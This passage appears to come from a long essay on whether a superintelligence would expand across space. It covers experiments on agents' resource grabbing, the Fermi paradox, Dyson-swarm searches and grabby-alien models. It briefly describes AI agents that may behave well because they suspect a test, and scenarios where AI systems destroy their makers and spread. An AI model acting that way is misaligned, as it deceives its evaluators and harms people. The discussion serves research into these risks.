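Present AI systems rarely gather more resources than a task requires, but we would expect this whether or not their successors expanded. Bostrom's argument applies to agents with mature technology, and an office agent with 5,000 spare credits has little use for them. It may leave them alone because its goal is bounded or because it lacks the means to benefit from them. A superintelligence would have the means, so only the first reason could apply to it.

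Later systems may also get their aims in other ways. A machine that learned mainly by completing long projects could be shaped much less by human writing than today's models are. It might revise its goals as it redesigned itself, or protect them from revision, in which case its early aims would matter a great deal. Nobody can tell from a conversation with a current model which of these would happen.

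Better experiments could still narrow the possibilities. Researchers could give an agent a task that requires 500 credits, with 500 available in one version, 5,000 in another and 500,000 in a third. The agent can take as many as it likes, knows how to use them, and keeps running after the task is done. If it takes about 500 every time, its goal looks bounded. If it takes everything available in all three versions, across many unrelated tasks, and keeps looking for more, that would be evidence of an open-ended goal. Taking 600 would be harder to interpret, because an agent with a modest goal may take extra as a safety margin. The researchers could then make success more certain and see whether the margin shrinks.

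A second test would be to offer an agent gambles whose results it could not undo. An agent that repeatedly risked a finished task for a small chance of a much larger gain would be behaving as if more were always better, while one that refused even favourable odds once it had enough would be behaving as if it were satisfied. Such refusals would be stronger evidence of bounded goals if they continued as models became more capable and found more uses for what they could take.

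An agent might also hold back because it suspected a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of that suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

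## What the absence of visible aliens says about expansion

Experiments on today's AI systems can only hint at what a superintelligence would do, but other civilisations may have built superintelligences long ago, and we might be able to see the results. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about aliens, "Where are they?" If advanced minds usually expand and many have arisen, some should have reached us by now or altered galaxies that we can see. Astronomers have found no sign of either.

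Fermi's question is usually asked about the Milky Way, which by most estimates a spreading civilisation could settle in roughly ten million years. Armstrong and Sandberg extend it to other galaxies by reversing their calculation of how far probes can travel, to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by today.

| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
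| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

A launch two billion years ago is plausible because, by one estimate, three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. An empty Milky Way would therefore not be enough to explain the absence of visible aliens. If each of the 2.57 million galaxies had only a one in a million chance of producing an expanding civilisation by then, the chance that none did would be about 8 per cent.

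### Few civilisations or quiet ones

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have arisen within range, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, independently of the others. The chance that none of them expanded is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. For N civilisations that each expand with a small probability q, the chance of silence is

$$(1-q)^N\approx e^{-Nq}.$$

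Only the product of N and q matters, so we cannot tell from silence which of the two is small. The sky would be silent about 90 per cent of the time if there were ten civilisations, each with a 1 per cent chance of expanding, or 1,000 civilisations, each with a 0.01 per cent chance. Anyone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before looking at the sky should still think so afterwards. Silence is evidence only against many civilisations combined with frequent expansion.

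According to several theories, many civilisations arise but stay quiet. Smart proposes that they turn inward, and Haqq-Misra and Baum argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that their growth is limited. Both theories face the objection that a single civilisation that kept expanding could spread far enough for us to see it.

A cause that affected every civilisation at once would not have this problem. An engineering limit that prevented machines from working after millions of years in space would stop all 1,000 civilisations. If we gave such a limit a 10 per cent chance beforehand and knew that the 1,000 civilisations existed, their silence would raise that chance to 99.96 per cent. But we don't know that they exist, and if they don't, that alone would explain the silence.

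A single early expander could also have caused the silence. The hidden police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would then already be everywhere, stopping anyone else from expanding. This theory does not require thousands of civilisations to reach the same decision, and a superintelligence without rivals would be well suited to suppressing expansion in this way. But the theory predicts the same sky as an empty universe does, so what we observe cannot support it. It also needs an explanation for why the expander left the Earth alone.

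### What the searches have covered

A Dyson swarm has to shed the energy it collects, normally as infrared heat. Jason Wright, Roger Griffith and colleagues described the largest search for such heat in papers of 2014 and 2015, using WISE satellite data on about 100,000 nearby galaxies. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), the search found no galaxy where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few where one could be using more than 50 per cent. The search would have detected a superintelligence that wanted all the energy it could get, but would probably have missed one that took 5 per cent of its galaxy's light.

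Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, looks for Dyson swarms around single stars in the Milky Way. In 2024 it reported seven candidates out of about five million stars, all red dwarfs with more infrared light than expected. Later that year Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars produced both the radio waves and the extra infrared, and that similar galaxies might explain the other four. Among five million stars, a few are likely to lie in front of such a galaxy by chance. In 2025, sharper radio images of one of the three sources showed what looks like a black hole pulling in matter at the centre of a distant galaxy. Nobody has confirmed any of the seven as a Dyson swarm.

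Radio searches cover much less. Another civilisation could pick up our ordinary transmissions from about 60 light years away, a tiny fraction of the Milky Way's width.

A civilisation might also expand without producing much heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the surveys are evidence against civilisations that harvest whole galaxies but do not rule out quiet expansion by machines. It favours looking for faint traces and for alien objects nearby, for example in photographs of the Moon's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg agree that expanding across the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Quiet expansion suits an agent that wants to guard territory or save resources for later better than one that wants as many paperclips as possible soon, because the second agent would run its factories at full power and give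 off a lot of heat.

### Why the fastest expanders are the hardest to see

Suppose a civilisation starts expanding a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from the start of its expansion would reach us after a billion years. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would take two billion years, so we would have a billion years to notice them coming. Probes at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive only about ten million years after that first light.

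Olson has built this effect into a model of the whole universe. Civilisations start to expand at random places and times, and each then occupies a growing sphere, much as bubbles form and grow in boiling water. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give the formulas. Let v be the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed, and α the number of new expanders per billion years in each cube of space a billion light years wide. The fraction of the universe that is now occupied, and the number of expanders we should expect to see, are

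$$1-e^{-\alpha v^3 s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha\,(1-v^3)\,s.$$

Here s, about 1,268 in these units, measures how much space and time we can see, weighted toward periods when planets were old enough for intelligent life. The table uses an α of 0.001, or roughly one new expander per billion years among a hundred million large galaxies. Olson considers a rate of this order typical.

| Speed of expansion | Share of the universe occupied | Expanders we should expect to see | Chance of seeing none |
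|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1% | 1.3 | 28% |
| 50% | 15% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.34 | 71% |
| 99% | 71% | 0.04 | 96% |

In the last row, superintelligences or their makers have taken most of the universe, but an observer in the remaining part would still almost certainly see no sign of them in the sky.

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2018) modelled 81 scenarios that varied the speed of expansion and the history of life. He estimated α by assuming that humanity appeared at an average time, or somewhat late, among civilisations that begin in unoccupied galaxies. In nearly every scenario, the nearest visible expander was likely to be more than 250 million light years away. At an expansion speed of 90 per cent of light speed, the expected number of visible expanders was always below one. Finding none among 100,000 nearby galaxies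 is therefore about what Olson's model predicts. That result mainly rules out slow expanders in a universe where humanity has arrived unusually late.

In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson calculates that the nearest expanding civilization, if any is visible, would typically cover roughly 1 per cent of the sky, or about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. He suggests looking very deeply in many narrow directions instead of surveying the whole sky. Looking in 100 random directions would give a 63 per cent chance of hitting a target of that size at least once.

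Seeing another expanding civilisation would be bad news for a superintelligence on Earth that wanted galaxies, because that civilisation's probes would already have covered much of the distance to us. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) derives the boundary that would form between the two. If the other civilisation were three billion light years away, and we saw it just as it began to expand and launched at once at the same speed, we would get only part of the space we could otherwise have taken. By the paper's formula, our share would be about 35 per cent at half the speed of light and about 6 per cent at 90 per cent of light speed.

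### The argument from our early arrival

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to think that expanders exist even though we see none. Its model starts from "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that most planets never complete them all. If a planet needs n hard steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of succeeding within time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

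The evidence for the number of hard steps comes from Earth. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. In the model, each hard step should take, on average, as long as the time left over at the end. This gives an estimate of about 12 steps from the first figure and about 4 from the second. Hanson and his co-authors use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

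Long-lived planets should therefore produce most civilisations, and 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun. That makes humanity look surprisingly early. Suppose the chance that a civilisation has appeared in a given region grows as the sixth power of the time since the Big Bang, until the universe is 100 billion years old. Only about one in 145,000 of the civilisations that appear in that period would appear in the first 13.8 billion years.

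Hanson and colleagues explain this with what they call grabby aliens, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilisations like ours from appearing there. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisations like ours can appear. If that sets a deadline of 20 billion years in the example, about 11 per cent of civilisations would have appeared by now, and the date of our appearance would no longer be surprising.

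"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we might meet them in 200 million to two billion years. They must expand fast, because we would see slow ones over large parts of the sky. Each grabby civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A superintelligence from Earth would then get less than one per cent of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate their fastest probes could reach.

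The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect our galaxy to have ever held even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby. For it to have held many, that fraction would have to be even smaller.

This argument assumes that we are surprisingly early, which depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Such planets may suffer from stellar flares or always keep the same side towards their star. Hanson and his co-authors reply that our earliness would still be puzzling unless these problems ruled out nearly all small stars. But if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, their own calculation with six steps puts us among roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations. That would be a mild coincidence and would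 give us little reason to believe that aliens hold half the universe.

### A different rule for reasoning about our own place

Olson and Ord start from nearly the same picture of expanding spheres but come to expect slow expansion. They use the self-indication assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers. This favours theories with more observers in our situation. Slow or rare expansion leaves more of the universe empty for civilisations like ours to appear in. Under this rule, we therefore divide the initial probability of each speed v by v³, and that of each chance q of expanding by q, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

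Suppose someone at first thinks 10 and 90 per cent of light speed are equally likely to be the practical limit. After the adjustment, the slow limit is 729 times as likely as the fast one, so its probability is 99.9 per cent. A search that finds nothing lowers this probability, because slow expanders would be easy to see. If the search would have found a tenth of the expanders in view, the probability falls to 88 per cent. If the search would have found all of them, the probability returns to 50 per cent. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanders existing surveys should have detected.

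The failure to find anyone does not reverse the adjustment to q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. Someone who thought that 1 per cent and 50 per cent were equally likely values for q should now give 98 per cent probability to the lower one. A low q would not by itself show that superintelligences stay at home, because q would also be low if most civilisations died out before building one.

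The two models reach opposite conclusions about speed largely because they use different rules for reasoning about our own position. Philosophers disagree about which rule is correct, and Olson and Ord say there are reasons to be sceptical of theirs. They offer a test of their reasoning, which must be wrong somewhere if spacecraft much faster than a tenth of light speed turn out to be practical for very long journeys.

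### Why we may simply be alone

Estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the absence of visible aliens seems paradoxical mainly because people use a single best guess for each factor.

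"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of intelligent life at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each factor, the chance is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, several are sometimes very small together, and the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

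The real uncertainty is far greater, above all about how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat the rate at which life begins as uncertain by dozens of powers of ten. Before considering the silence, they get a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The silence raises the first to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low figures use only searches of nearby stars, and the high ones assume that a civilisation in the Milky Way would have spread to our location by now.

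The absence of visible aliens lowers the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of two at most. We already knew so little about the origin of life that its rarity could easily explain the silence. If life turned out to begin easily, this explanation would be much weaker, and the silence would be stronger evidence about what civilisations do later.

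The probabilities depend on how widely the three researchers spread their uncertainty, which is partly a matter of judgement. But their conclusion about what we can infer from the silence holds under large changes to that spread. It fails only if the uncertainty about the early steps spans less than about seven powers of ten, or if the later factors are also radically uncertain. Their estimate that we are probably alone conflicts with the grabby model, in which expanders are common, but both are compatible with the absence of visible aliens.

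### Superintelligence as the cause of the silence

AI might be the reason we see no aliens. In an article for The Conversation, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that civilisations tend to develop superintelligence before they settle other planets. Competing military AI systems might then destroy their makers and themselves. He estimates that a civilisation able to send radio signals might typically last less than 100 years.

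Short lifetimes could explain why we hear no signals. If a new civilisation appeared in the Milky Way every 20 years and each lasted a century, only about five would exist at any time. But expansion leaves lasting effects, so the relevant number is how many civilisations have ever existed. At the same rate, 250 million would have appeared over five billion years. If one in a million had survived and expanded, or left machines that did, there would have been 250 expansions.

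If a superintelligence kills its makers and survives, something able to build probes remains. Suppose that half of 1,000 civilisations lost control to a superintelligence, and that each superintelligence had only a 1 per cent chance of expanding. The chance that none expanded would still be less than 1 per cent. AI takeover therefore explains the absence of visible aliens only if the machines nearly always stay where they are or die out too. Armstrong and Sandberg add that any extinction has to happen before the first probes leave, and that the time between inventing the dangerous technology and launching probes could be only a few decades.

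Olson points out that this applies even if aliens are naturally modest. They might all be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", but one carelessly designed superintelligence could still expand without limit. He writes that if instrumental convergence is right, such accidents could be among the largest visible events in the universe. We see none, which is some evidence that technological civilisations are few, that such accidents are infrequent, or that the machines don't usually expand, but it doesn't show which.

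The silence should therefore change a forecast about our own superintelligence more if we think there have been many others. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, that superintelligences never expand and that about half of them do. If they also see a 90 per cent chance that dozens have existed where we would have noticed any expansion, and a 10 per cent chance that none have, the silence should raise their confidence in the first theory from 50 to 91 per cent. If they reverse those chances, it should rise only to 53 per cent.
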